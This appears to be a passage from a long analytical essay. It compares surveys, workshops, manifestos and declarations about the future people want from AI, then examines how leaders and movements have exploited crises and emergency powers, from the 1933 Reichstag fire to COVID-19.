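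A Korean summary of the survey, Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes the method. The public sample was 10,980 members of an online panel, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. For each of eight tasks, people said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The public could also answer "don't know", and 12 to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Among the people who gave an answer, 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If 15% of adults had no view on that question, about 33% of all adults expected one. The 39% figure also changed quickly, rising to 44% in a second poll in September.

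These are forecasts, but they affect which visions seem worth discussing. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Someone who expects 28% has little reason to plan for a life without jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labour market. If so, the gap may narrow as more people use stronger models.

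Other surveys find similar gaps between specialists and the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Experts and the public agreed that AI would harm elections and personal relationships. Similarly, psychologists have found that when people imagine the future in general, they picture humanity growing more capable and communities growing weaker.

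Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% by August 2023 and has changed little since. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. That fits Jasanoff and Kim's contrast between the two countries' attitudes to nuclear power. But someone who is more concerned might want to ban AI, tax it, or just keep it out of their children's school, so a government can learn little from these surveys about what to do.

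### What people want

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its AI model, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the answers of 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and then asked why the person wanted that. Claude later sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories.

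| Main wish | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Doing better or more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising everyday life | 13.5% |
| More time for family and leisure | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving problems such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Starting or expanding a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

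Most of these people were describing a better life for themselves, and fewer than one in ten described a better society. The words "for you" probably encouraged that. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer. Helping people with disabilities came second, with 36%. The least popular hopes included therapy and reducing loneliness, where AI might replace other people.

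Almost nobody opposes curing cancer, so agreement on that goal gives little guidance for policy. People disagree more about work. About 28% of the Claude users mainly wanted to do better work or build a business, while 21% mainly wanted more free time or financial independence. The second group may not want to stop working altogether, but the split resembles the choice in the 2021 World Economic Forum report between AI that improves jobs and AI that lets people live without them.

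Wishes also varied by region. In East Asia, 15% wanted financial independence above all, often so they could support their parents. In Central and South Asia, learning mattered more than elsewhere, and some interviewees mentioned a shortage of teachers. Almost half of interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, so the overall percentages mostly reflect what people in richer countries want.

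The interviewees also already liked AI enough to use it. Anthropic classed 67% of them as positive about it, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's figures for the American public unless Claude users are unusual. Many still had mixed feelings. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. The interview format may partly explain these mixed feelings, because the interviewer first asked for a hope and then asked how AI might develop in ways that went against it.

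### When agreement has a price

Americans widely agree that somebody should restrain AI. In the YouGov survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating it, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But a majority wanted the government to have more than a minimal role in only two of the eight areas YouGov asked about, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

Support also seems to fall when people have to give something up. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of Americans put "prioritise safety over growth" among their top three answers, but only 27% chose slowing AI development for the sake of safety. The three-answer limit exaggerates this gap, though, because someone who favoured slowing down could have already used their choices on legal liability, safety and an independent watchdog.

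In a Gallup poll of just over 3,000 Americans in spring 2025, by contrast, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But most of them may not see slower AI as much of a sacrifice, since more of them are worried about AI than excited about it. A better test would name a sacrifice they would mind. Anthropic didn't ask the people who hope for a cancer cure how many years they would wait for it in exchange for safer AI, which is the tradeoff MacAskill expects governments to face.

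People resist AI more when it affects their own work. Three-quarters of Americans in the YouGov survey thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks they thought it did best, such as research and data analysis. A politician who promised these voters faster science could find that they object to using AI to achieve it.

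Climate researchers have measured more directly how agreement changes when people are asked to contribute money. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and reported in 2024 that 89% wanted their government to do more about climate change, while 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to help. People underestimated this willingness, guessing on average that only 43% of their compatriots would contribute. Anthropic reports no such comparison for AI, so its surveys can show that many people have similar hopes but can't show a shared vision.

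### A workshop about the world in ten years

Surveys give people little chance to work out what their hopes would require. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop where participants tried to do this. The organisers asked them to imagine that ten years had passed and to "picture the world you want to live in". Groups of seven to nine people then worked back from that world to what should happen now, and ended with a list of questions for researchers.

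Seventy-five people registered: 41 academics, 15 people from charities or other civil society groups, 11 from companies, seven from governments and one from a foundation. Most lived in the United States. The organisers looked for experience with open-source software or with AI's effects on equality, human rights or sustainability. They also wanted a range of professions, but they weren't trying to represent the public. A group recruited this way is unlikely to include many people who think AI companies should be left alone.

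The groups pictured similar futures in which everyone had what they needed for a dignified life, AI strengthened human relationships instead of replacing them, and communities had real power over how companies and governments used it. Participants wanted AI to be a shared public resource, so nearly all of them considered openness important.

They disagreed about what openness should mean. Some called for laws that would force companies to publish their models, or at least make them available to researchers. Others proposed limits where publication could do harm. Some wanted more models to be open, while others cared more about whether people had the computers and training to use the models. A legislator who agreed with the whole vision still could not tell from it whether to make OpenAI publish its most powerful model.

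This is better evidence than a comparison of two polls that agreement weakens as people get more specific, because the same people made the general statements and the specific proposals over a few hours. But the researchers mostly inferred the disagreements from proposals that were hard to reconcile. The organisers chose not to seek a consensus because they thought this could silence minorities. If someone had asked the participants to settle on a law, they might have found a compromise.

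### Three manifestos

Public disagreements about AI are much sharper than those at the workshop. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, each from a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI already does, particularly to marginalised groups.

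Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text along four dimensions:

- what society would look like in the future;
- which groups would win or lose, and which values mattered;
- how AI fitted into the history of science and technology;
- whether people could still change AI's course.

| Text | The future | Winners and losers | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | AI with the wrong goals takes control and destroys humanity | Whoever controls AI gains briefly, then everyone loses | Countries jointly halt AI or regulate it strictly, and build an "off switch" |
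| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Growth brings abundance, perhaps beyond Earth | Entrepreneurs lead, and markets spread the gains | Governments stay out of the way |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Communities shape technology together and can refuse it | People whom the industry has excluded gain power | Developers answer to the people they affect |

Only Andreessen and DAIR describe a future they want. MIRI puts survival first and writes mostly about what would prevent survival. The futures Andreessen and DAIR want are hard to combine, since Andreessen treats most restrictions as a threat to progress, while DAIR regards refusing a harmful system as progress. MIRI and DAIR disagree about what the danger is, but both think people should sometimes refuse to build a technology they could build, so they might support the same measures for different reasons.

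Manifestos tend to exaggerate differences, and one text can't represent a camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot. They make the more ambitious claim that all three camps treat AI's course as already fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. Their own findings seem to conflict with this claim, because an off switch and a right of refusal both assume that people can change course. They also didn't trace the influence of any of the texts on a law.

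Government documents are closer to policy than surveys are. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state had to lead, but they envisioned societies with different politics and economics. Rival governments can all call AI inevitable without sharing any goal, and if each treats that inevitability as a reason to move faster, their agreement makes coordination harder.

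### Vanguard visions

The most detailed pictures of life with advanced AI come from people who are building it. In 2015 Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who studied synthetic biology, introduced the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small group at the forefront of a new technology projects and hopes others will adopt. Because the group understands the technology better than almost anyone, it claims authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable. Its claim to know what is possible often has some basis, but knowing how to train a model does little to qualify someone to decide how other people should live.

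Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applied the idea to two essays from the autumn of 2024 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. One was Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long. The other was Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, with its hopes for curing most diseases and for the lasting victory of liberal democracy. Barkett read them closely and found four rhetorical moves in both:

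- Each author denies being a prophet and then makes sweeping predictions.
- Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, so that other paths hardly come up.
- Each admits that there are serious risks but fits them into a hopeful story.
- Each implies that companies like his own are essential to a good outcome, without dwelling on the fact that they sell AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and have different attitudes to risk, so Barkett expected their leaders to want to sound different. He takes the similarity between their visions as a sign that the companies' position in society produces this kind of vision, whatever their leaders' personalities. He adds that imitation and investor pressure may explain some of the similarity.

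Barkett studied only two essays, from two AI companies, so he can't tell whether what he found reflects the writers' positions or the conventions of hopeful essays. Schneier and Sanders, who don't run AI companies, also admit the harms of AI before making a hopeful case. A useful comparison would include optimistic essays by academics, trade unionists and civil servants. Executives would also find it difficult to avoid Barkett's categories, because discussing the risks at length counts as the third move and ignoring them looks reckless. Barkett didn't study how readers responded, so he can't tell whether the two essays made anyone more willing to let companies decide.

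His point about who gets to write visions is stronger. Both essays present the world's poor mostly as people whom AI will rescue from disease or poverty, and the poor had no part in writing either one. When Anthropic interviewed people in sub-Saharan Africa, many talked about starting businesses without the capital or staff they would otherwise need, which is a more active role than either essay gives them. But Anthropic chose the questions and its own model sorted the answers, so even this research leaves a good deal of authority with the vanguard.

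### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The coalition behind the pro-human AI principles published them in March 2026 as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Hardin, the coalition's members wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Endorsers on the right included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Those on the left included Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, including trade unions, Christian groups and the Institute for Family Studies. About half work mainly on AI or other technology, and none is a leading AI developer.

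The declaration also brought together two of the three camps that Oldenburg and Papyshev describe. Its endorsers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who has criticised such warnings for drawing attention away from the power of technology companies. People who share Andreessen's views would agree with little of it.

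The declaration contains 33 principles under five themes. Two of the themes name something that its authors want people to have: "Protecting the Human Experience" and "Human Agency and Liberty". The other three set limits or duties, by keeping humans in charge, preventing the concentration of power and holding companies accountable. The balance tips further towards limits in the principles that Hardin singles out:

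1. Humanity must remain in control of AI.
2. Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.
3. AI must not have legal personhood.
4. Labels must tell people whether they are dealing with a bot.
5. Executives must face criminal liability for certain serious harms.

All five say what AI or its makers may not do, or must do to avoid harm. Human control could be called a wanted future, as an intact ozone layer could, but the phrase doesn't describe how people would live. The signatories would probably find that much harder to agree on. The Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America may both want to protect children from manipulative chatbots but disagree about most of what children should learn at school.

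The declaration has some advantages over a survey as a tool for coordination. The people who ratified it did so together, so each knows what the others endorsed. Some of its limits, such as the requirement that companies label their bots, are also about as easy to check as Schelling's "no gas".

"Humanity must remain in control" is much vaguer. It was the most popular of the principles in polling, with 83% of Americans agreeing. Few people would say they wanted humanity to lose control, and the statement leaves open which humans should have it. YouGov's respondents had little confidence in the likely candidates. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 20% trusted the federal government, the same share as for international bodies. Independent experts did best, with 43%, which is still less than a majority.

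Nothing so far suggests that the declaration has changed a law. Its effect on the coalition may matter more at first, because groups that have already agreed on 33 principles can support the same bill more quickly. The Future of Life Institute has also begun a separate advertising campaign in five states, costing up to $8 million. If legislators there pass new rules, it will be hard to separate the influence of the principles from that of the advertisements.

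### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The G20, a group of large economies, includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover most of the countries able to build the most powerful AI.

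Burnham proposed that the compact cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The first three are limits or duties. Only beneficial use points to a future that anyone might want, and governments would still have to decide what counts as a benefit and who should receive it. A country that hopes to replace half its civil servants with AI and one that hopes to protect their jobs could both sign. Like MacAskill's viatopia, the compact does not specify a final goal.

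The G20 works by consensus, so its most reluctant member has much influence over the text. Its members already welcomed a version of the OECD's principles in 2019, and a second general statement would add little. Independent checks could add more, but only if governments agreed on who would carry them out and what they could see. Inspections of each other's laboratories might help reassure the United States and China, and cooperation in the assurance game depends on this reassurance. But the inspectors would be looking at what both countries regard as strategic secrets.

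By early December 2026, Burnham's plan had produced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but no text that other governments could sign. It may also have delayed binding rules at home. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come first. Waiting makes sense if the talks succeed, because companies would then face similar rules in every large economy, but if the talks drag on, Britain will have neither the compact nor an AI law.

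## Emergencies and crises: what leaders and movements made of them

People gain power from a frightening event only if someone explains what it means and others believe the explanation. Political scientists have two main theories of how this happens.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). An issue becomes securitised when someone presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that the normal rules no longer apply. If no audience accepts this, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue. The theory describes warnings of real and imaginary invasions in the same way, so it can't be used to identify opportunists. Buzan and his colleagues usually preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because talk of survival tends to end debate.

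In a 2009 article on 15 crises, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell examined who wins when politicians try to exploit a crisis. They described crisis exploitation as a contest between rival accounts of what went wrong. Office-holders usually say the trouble came from outside, while their opponents blame negligence.

Both theories describe roughly the same steps:

1. Someone frames an event or trend as a serious threat.
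2. They say who is to blame.
3. They propose measures that people would normally resist.
4. An audience, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts or refuses.

The public sometimes rejects a leader's account of a threat. On 11 March 2004, three days before a Spanish general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government insisted that Basque separatists were most likely responsible. Evidence soon pointed to jihadists, many voters decided that ministers were misleading them, and the governing party lost an election it had expected to win. Mueller (2018), a political scientist, makes a similar point about threats in general, noting that Americans accepted that terrorism was a grave danger but were unmoved by warnings about genetically modified food.

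Politicians also spread fear when there is little to exploit. MILAB's *New publication on illiberal policy frames and crisis narratives* (2025) summarises research by Miklós Sebők and colleagues on how legislators in Austria, Germany, Hungary and the United States talked about migration and COVID-19. The legislators' use of illiberal arguments did not closely follow the number of asylum seekers or COVID-19 casualties. The researchers interpret this as steady fear-mongering. If they are right, studies that begin with a crisis will miss much of what opportunists do.

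### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Adolf Hitler had been chancellor of Germany for four weeks when the parliament building, the Reichstag, burned on the night of 27 February 1933. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, at the scene. Most historians think he acted alone, though some suspect that the Nazis were involved. With an election six days away, the government announced that the fire was the signal for a communist uprising.

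The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree. It suspended the constitution's protection of personal liberty, free speech, assembly and private correspondence "until further notice", and allowed the national government to take over the powers of the German states. By the end of April, police and Nazi stormtroopers had imprisoned roughly 25,000 people in Prussia alone.

At first, Hitler needed to convince only Hindenburg. Article 48 of the constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let the Reichstag revoke them, but Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag at the start of February. Germans were also used to emergency rule. When the Reichstag revoked a decree in July 1930, Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decree again. In 1932 he issued about 60 decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

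Hitler then had to convince voters and the new parliament. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote on 5 March, up from 33.1% in November, and their nationalist allies won another 8%. On 23 March the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws without parliament. The 81 communist members were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and stormtroopers lined the hall. Even if every absent member had voted against the act, 69% of the 647 members would still have supported it, just over the two-thirds that a constitutional change required.

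It is hard to measure how much the Reichstag fire helped the Nazis. They gained almost 11 percentage points between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933, but by March they also controlled the radio and much of the police, and were beating up their opponents. Hitler had wanted to end the republic for years and might well have found another pretext.

Germany's case fits the claim that opportunists do better where people share no vision of the future. In November 1932, half the voters chose either the Nazis or the communists, who both wanted to replace the republic but with incompatible societies. The communists also gave Hitler and the conservatives a common enemy, and Hayek thought people agree more easily on an enemy than on a positive task. But Germany also had about six million unemployed, and the Nazis offered a vision of their own.

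Emergency powers had saved democracy in Finland a year earlier. When the far-right Lapua Movement began an armed rebellion in 1932, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud ended it with a law that the movement had demanded for use against communists. The presidents of the two countries had broadly similar legal powers but used them for opposite purposes.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had little evidence of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, so they estimated how many it could build.

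| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| American intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, August 1958 | 500 in 1960, and 1,000 in 1961 |
| American intelligence estimate, early 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961 |
| American intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | about 4 |

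Alsop expected the United States to have only 70 missiles in 1961. Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a coming missile gap in August 1958 and repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap. Spy plane photographs had shown no sign of large numbers of missiles, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he wouldn't publish secret evidence to win an argument. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, a margin so small that almost any issue could have decided the election, so nobody can show that the missile gap did.

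Satellite photographs soon showed that there was no missile gap. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw none, but the White House denied that he had reached that conclusion. The administration did not publicly set out America's large lead until October.

The United States kept building missiles anyway. Eisenhower had planned for about 540 Minuteman missiles and 19 submarines armed with Polaris missiles, but the country eventually reached 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara told Kennedy that he couldn't ask Congress for fewer missiles without getting "murdered". Total defence spending rose by about 5%, from $49.6 billion in the 1961 financial year to $52.3 billion in 1962. Much of that increase went to conventional forces during a crisis over Berlin, so the false alarm had a clearer effect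 on the number of missiles than on the overall budget.

Official estimates in 1958 supported Kennedy's warnings of a missile gap, so he was not simply inventing a threat. By 1960 the estimates had fallen sharply but still allowed for a Soviet lead, and historians disagree about how much he learned from his briefings. The case for calling him an opportunist is strongest after McNamara's remark, when the White House let the public keep believing in a gap. The air force and the missile manufacturers also gained from high estimates.

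This episode counts against the idea that a common purpose protects people from the exploitation of fear. The charge of falling behind the Soviet Union was so damaging because both American parties wanted the country to stay ahead, and voters knew it.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

About nine in ten national constitutions allow for a state of emergency. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, which shows how much the estimate depends on researchers' choices.

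The measure of erosion comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess countries' political systems. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article by the same two researchers, reports 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown in the data for those decades. The researchers accounted for economic development and inequality. When serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

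A 75% increase can still leave the risk low. If 2% of democracies eroded in a normal year, 3.5% would erode in a year with an emergency, so most emergencies would end without lasting damage.

The larger problem is reverse causality, because leaders who already want to seize power also declare emergencies. Suppose there are 1,000 democracies and emergencies do no harm. Would-be autocrats lead 200 of them. Half of these leaders declare an emergency, and democracy erodes in 30% of their countries whether or not they declare one. In the other 800 countries, a fifth of leaders declare an emergency, and democracy erodes in 5% of countries either way. Democracy then erodes in 38 of the 260 countries with an emergency, or 14.6%, and in 62 of the 740 without one, or 8.4%. Democracies therefore appear 74% more likely to erode under an emergency, although the emergencies had no effect.

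In their first edition, Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, a symptom of a serious illness that may also make it worse. Turkey probably fits that description. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years before the failed coup of 2016. After it, he used emergency decrees to close 1,500 civil groups, and his government dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs.

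Natural disasters make it partly possible to separate the effects of emergency powers from leaders' motives, because a leader who wants more power can't cause an earthquake. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, examined consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Declaring an emergency after a natural disaster was not associated with democratic decline, but declaring one over a domestic event of human origin was. If emergency powers were enough to damage a democracy, declarations after disasters should have had the same effect. The difference suggests that leaders' motives or conflict within the country matter, though governments may also take narrower powers after a flood than after a riot.

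Counts of declared emergencies leave out leaders who use emergency powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government combined formal emergency powers with a stream of presidential orders, which together amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

### Votes after financial crises

Opposition movements can use a crisis too. In *Going to extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) collected the results of more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by an average of 30% in relative terms, so a party with 6% of the vote would rise to about 8%.

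Funke and colleagues found no similar shift after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that didn't involve banks. People lose their jobs then too, so hardship alone doesn't seem to drive voters to the far right.

Blame may explain the difference. When banks fail, voters can blame the people who took risks and the governments that rescued them. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters are then drawn to far-right rhetoric, which often blames minorities or foreigners. They add in their VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, that the far left did not gain as much. This is odd if anger at bankers is the whole explanation, since the far left criticizes bankers more.

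Reverse causality is less worrying here than in the study of emergencies, because a rising far-right vote is unlikely to make banks collapse. Something else, such as years of weak government, could still cause both. The vote figures also don't measure how many far-right politicians were opportunists, and some presumably believed what they said.

Leaders already in office may be the greater danger. In *How Economic Crises Make Incumbent Leaders Change Their Regimes from Within*, Djuve and Knutsen used global data from the past two centuries and found that an economic crisis raises the risk of a leader changing the political system from within about as much as it raises the risk of a coup. For example, Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, shut down Congress in April 1992 after years of economic trouble and an insurgency. Changes from within seldom made a country more democratic.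 Djuve and Knutsen suggest that people more readily tolerate extreme measures in a crisis.

### Emergency powers during COVID-19

In early 2020 almost every government faced the same threat within a few weeks. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, recorded how governments in 144 countries responded. They did not count lockdowns or postponed elections as violations of democratic standards in themselves. They looked for seven things:

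- discrimination against particular groups;
- breaches of rights that international law never allows governments to suspend, such as freedom from torture;
- violent or abusive enforcement;
- emergency measures without a time limit;
- excessive limits on the legislature;
- official disinformation about the virus;
- restrictions on the media.

Research assistants scored each country's violations from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). By December 2020, 90 countries had seriously restricted the media and 51 had imposed emergency measures without a time limit. Abusive enforcement was widespread in only six. The media figure probably overstates the pandemic's effect, because the researchers couldn't always separate new restrictions from old ones.

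V-Dem continued the count until June 2021. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, report how many countries fell into each group:

| Violations | April–June 2020 | April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

Most governments did not keep increasing their control as the pandemic went on. Kolvani and colleagues conclude that the worst fears for democracy had not come true, though many emergency measures still had no end date. Countries that were less democratic in 2019 generally committed more violations, but 35 democracies committed moderate or major ones at some point.

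Governments often said that these measures saved lives. Edgell and colleagues found no overall relationship between violations and reported deaths from COVID-19, after allowing for health spending, the age of the population and other differences. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths, probably because their governments could hide deaths more easily. The overall result was similar for excess deaths, which are harder to hide, but only 63 countries had those figures and none was in sub-Saharan Africa. This is reasonable evidence against the excuse that emergencies require such violations. We can learn little from it about whether lockdowns worked, because the researchers didn't count an ordinary lockdown as a violation.

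### Terror warnings and a president's approval

While researchers were testing in laboratories how threats affected support for George W. Bush, the American government was issuing real terror warnings. In 2004 the sociologist Robb Willer compared the dates of these warnings with 131 Gallup polls taken since 2001. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although terror warnings have no obvious connection to the economy.

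*The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used two national surveys and a series of surveys in Michigan to examine how fear of terrorism affected approval of President Bush. Terrorism warnings made people more worried about an attack but did not affect their approval of Bush. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who worried more about terrorism were more likely to approve of him, but by the spring of 2004 they were less likely to. Fear seems to have helped Bush while voters saw him as their protector, then hurt him once they began to doubt his handling of the threat.

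Whitaker's *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals* found that the government tended to issue warnings when Bush's approval was low. This is the best evidence here of opportunism, since real threats should not depend on the polls. But it also weakens Willer's finding that warnings raised his approval. Suppose a president's true approval is 55%, polls vary by a few points, and officials issue a warning whenever a poll shows 52%. The next poll will, on average, show 55%, so the warning will appear to have added three points even if nobody noticed it. Whitaker's experiments found no link between people's reactions to news about terrorism and their approval of the president.

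Wider evidence suggests that terrorism has a small effect on political attitudes. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2022) combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 participants and found that terrorism was associated with slightly more support for leaders, more conservative views and more hostility to outsiders. The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* reports on research that compared answers given before and after jihadist attacks in surveys that were already under way. The surge of support for Bush in September 2001 now looks like an exception.

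### People who want chaos

Some people may welcome disorder for its own sake. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a "need for chaos" scale, which measures how far people agree with statements like "I think society should be burned to the ground" and "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another statement is that society's institutions are beyond repair and people need to tear them down and start again.

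In eight American studies that Petersen and his colleagues published in 2023, people who scored high on a "need for chaos" scale were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, even after the researchers allowed for party loyalty. High scores were most common among people who cared a great deal about status and felt that society had pushed them aside. Petersen and his colleagues think such people hope to rise if the present order collapses. Fromm's account of despair is similar but puts less emphasis on ambition. The studies mostly measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

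Early results from the project attracted attention because they seemed to show that chaos was popular. About 24% of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground, though this doesn't mean that a quarter of Americans literally want to burn it down. Around 40% agreed with a statement about tearing institutions down. A later study of Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, which also involved the same three researchers, separated people who enjoyed destruction from those who wanted to rebuild society. The second group would be a natural audience for a positive vision, but also for a revolutionary.

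Careless answers can inflate the numbers too. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that around 4 to 7% of respondents in several online polls gave bogus answers, and that these people tended to say yes to everything. This hardly affects estimates of common views, but it can badly distort estimates of rare ones. If 5% of people truly want society to burn and another 5% agree with whatever they read, about 10% of respondents will seem to want it, twice the real number. The scale makes this worse because agreeing always counts as wanting chaos. The link with rumours is more believable than the headline percentages, although people who say yes to everything would strengthen that link as well.

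### What limits abuse

Peltz found that leaders were less likely to abuse an emergency in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency laws. Countries with good courts tend to have other advantages, so this doesn't prove that the courts made the difference. The research review *COVID-19 and democracy* cites a study that found a similar pattern during the pandemic, when countries with a stronger rule of law had a lower risk of democratic decline.

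Individual rulings show more clearly how courts can stop a leader. In March 2020 the prime minister of Lesotho declared an emergency and suspended parliament. The High Court ruled the suspension illegal the next month, and parliament returned. Lesotho's score on V-Dem's index of violations fell from 0.4 to 0.1 by June 2021. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions, but he defied them, and in May 2021 his allies removed judges who had ruled against him.

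Courts can also hinder the response to an emergency. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts forced governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

Time limits are the simplest safeguard, but they work badly when renewal is easy. Bukele declared a new emergency over gang violence in March 2022. El Salvador's constitution limits it to 30 days at a time, but his party controls the legislature and has repeatedly renewed it. Hitler's Enabling Act had a four-year limit, but by 1937 no one was left who could refuse to extend it. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions contain far more about how an emergency begins than about how it ends, and that renewal has become routine in the United States. American presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

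The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal of emergency powers should need a larger majority than the one before, rising from a simple majority to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. South Africa has a milder version, in which parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60% after that. A rising threshold gives the opposition a veto without stopping a government from acting quickly at the start, but it assumes that the opposition is free to vote. The Enabling Act of 1933 won 83% of the votes cast, which would have met Ackerman's 80% threshold.

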